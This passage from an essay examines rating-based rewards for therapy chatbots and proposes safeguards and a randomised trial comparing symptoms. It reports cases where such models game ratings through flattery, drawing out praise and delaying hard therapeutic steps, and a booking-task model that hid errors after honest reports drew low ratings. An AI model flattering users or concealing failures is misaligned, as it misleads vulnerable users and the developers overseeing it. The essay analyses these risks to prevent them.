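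*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes a counselling model that is rewarded both for improving the client's emotional state and for moving through the stages of counselling. It gets a larger reward for moving forward when the client is feeling good, and a penalty for straying from the process. This is closer to Bordin's idea of the alliance than rewarding mood alone, because it counts the work of therapy as well as the bond. But a model could learn to save difficult steps for clients who are already cheerful, and depressed clients might then wait a long time for the part that helps.

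None of the projects described here, including *When Clients Stop Following*, uses the score of an alliance questionnaire as the reward. A judge like the one Li and colleagues built to assist counsellors could supply such a score, but its known mistakes would matter much more in training. It gave high scores to polite clients who were withdrawing from therapy, so a chatbot trained on its scores could learn to draw out thanks and praise.

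Models could also practise on simulated clients whose trust can break down. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) presents a system in which ordinary therapeutic tasks can strain the alliance and the counsellor has to repair it before revising the plan. Licensed therapists found the ruptures plausible and most of the repairs appropriate. This practice might stop a model from abandoning a useful task as soon as a client objects, but plausible dialogues aren't evidence that real clients would benefit.

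*The Thinking Therapist* (2025) describes a model trained to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while acting on their values. An AI judge scored 900 simulated sessions. The study didn't assess how an alliance forms over several sessions or how symptoms change. None of the reward signals in these projects included a real client's symptoms weeks later, and the tests relied on simulated clients, stored messages or experts' opinions.

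### What ratings are good for

Developers still have good reasons to collect ratings. Ratings cost little to collect, arrive the same day, and apply to a specific reply or conversation. A symptom score takes weeks and reflects hundreds of replies, as well as everything else that happened to the person in that time, so developers can't use it to tell which replies to encourage. Without ratings, they would have to rely on expert opinion, and experts often disagree about borderline advice.

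Low ratings are probably more trustworthy than high ones. A reply that ignores the question or insults the user will annoy people and fail to help them, so ratings and outcomes should mostly agree at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In psychotherapy, clients with weaker alliances are also more likely to drop out. A chatbot's users can leave even more easily, so a low rating may be the last chance to find out why. Whether such ratings predict who will leave still needs to be tested.

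Users' opinions also matter whether or not their symptoms improve. Someone who finds a chatbot cold or condescending has a legitimate complaint even if their PHQ-9 score is falling. Many people want company or a place to think aloud, and for them a good conversation may be the whole purpose. These ratings become a problem when a developer treats them as proof that the chatbot works as a treatment, or trains on them so heavily that the model learns to please users at the expense of every other goal.

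### Safer ways to use them

One modest improvement is to ask about tasks and goals rather than the bond. In *Alliance in internet-based interventions*, task and goal ratings predicted outcome better than bond ratings did. Under the generous assumptions of the best-of-16 calculation, the gain would be 0.44 standard deviations with task ratings, 0.34 with goal ratings and 0.21 with bond ratings.

Task and goal items are a better starting point because a user has to think about the work to answer them, but training could weaken this advantage. A chatbot can raise agreement on goals by accepting whatever goal the user brings, such as winning an argument with a sister. It can also persuade the user that a useless exercise is the right one. These items therefore need the same checks as any other rating.

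Developers can also limit how much a high rating counts. Suppose the reward is the same for every reply outside the lowest-rated 30%. In the flattery example, the chatbot would then choose at random among those replies, and only about 1.4% of its choices would be flattery, even with 500 replies to choose from. The expected gain would be about 0.10 standard deviations. That is less than the 0.24 from choosing the highest-rated of 16 replies, but choosing from more replies wouldn't turn the gain into a loss.

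Even a rule that only penalizes low ratings can train a model to behave badly. In the booking task, users gave low ratings when the model honestly reported an error, and the model learned to hide it. Marta gave her lowest session rating after talking about a death she had been avoiding. It is therefore safer to treat a low rating as a reason to follow up than as an automatic penalty. The chatbot could ask what was missing, as therapists do with the Session Rating Scale, and a person could read a sample of these conversations before any of them entered the training data.

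Following up with users later measures something closer to the outcome developers care about. Developers could ask users to complete a PHQ-9 when they start and again after eight weeks, and use the results to choose between versions of a model. But the people who reply may be the ones who are doing well. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks, but those participants had signed up for a study through a recruitment website. Developers of an ordinary app would probably get replies from a much smaller share of users. And if users could choose which version to use, a difference in scores might only reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

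### A randomised check

The most direct check is to assign people at random to the current model or to a new version that earns higher ratings, and then compare their symptoms. A reasonable trial could work like this:

1. Recruit adults with at least moderate depression, meaning a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and refer anyone in immediate danger to human care. Both versions must already have passed safety tests.
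2. Assign each person to one version for eight weeks without saying which.
3. Collect ratings after conversations in the first two weeks, including task and goal items.
4. Measure depression at eight weeks and again at six months, outside the chatbot. Neither version should have access to the scores, or it might coach people on how to answer.
5. Follow up everyone, including people who stopped using the chatbot after a day.

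The main outcome would be the eight-week PHQ-9 score, adjusted for the starting score. Without that adjustment, each group needs about 15.7/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. If starting and final scores correlate at .50, the adjustment reduces this by a quarter, to about 11.8/d². Allowing for one person in five dropping out raises it to about 14.7/d².

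| Difference to detect (d) | Points on the PHQ-9, if the standard deviation is 5 | People to recruit in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 368 | about 740 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,472 | about 2,940 |

The larger trial is the better choice, because two versions of the same chatbot are unlikely to differ by a full point. It is only somewhat bigger than the advice trial, though people with depression are harder to recruit than the general public. If the measured difference were zero, the 95% interval would extend about 0.07 standard deviations in each direction, so the developer could rule out average harm of more than about a third of a PHQ-9 point.

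An average can still hide harm to a few people. If 2% of users were as easy to exploit as those in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a trial of this size would include only about 30 of them in each group. Besides comparing averages, the researchers should count the people who got clearly worse and read their conversations. A third group without a chatbot would show whether either version was better than nothing, but it would require about 1,500 more people.

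A successful trial would justify releasing that one version. It wouldn't show that the rating is a reliable guide for the next round of training, because two versions provide only one comparison. To test the rating, a company could randomly assign 6,000 people to ten versions and see whether the better-rated versions also reduced symptoms more. It should collect ratings from half of each group and symptom scores from the other half. Otherwise, a version whose users happened to be more cheerful would look better on both measures.

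With only ten versions of the model, a correlation of .60 between average ratings and average outcomes would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.05 to .89, so the estimate would be rough. It would also apply only to versions that differ from each other about as much as these ten do. If the company then trained the model much harder on the same rating, it would need to measure symptoms again.
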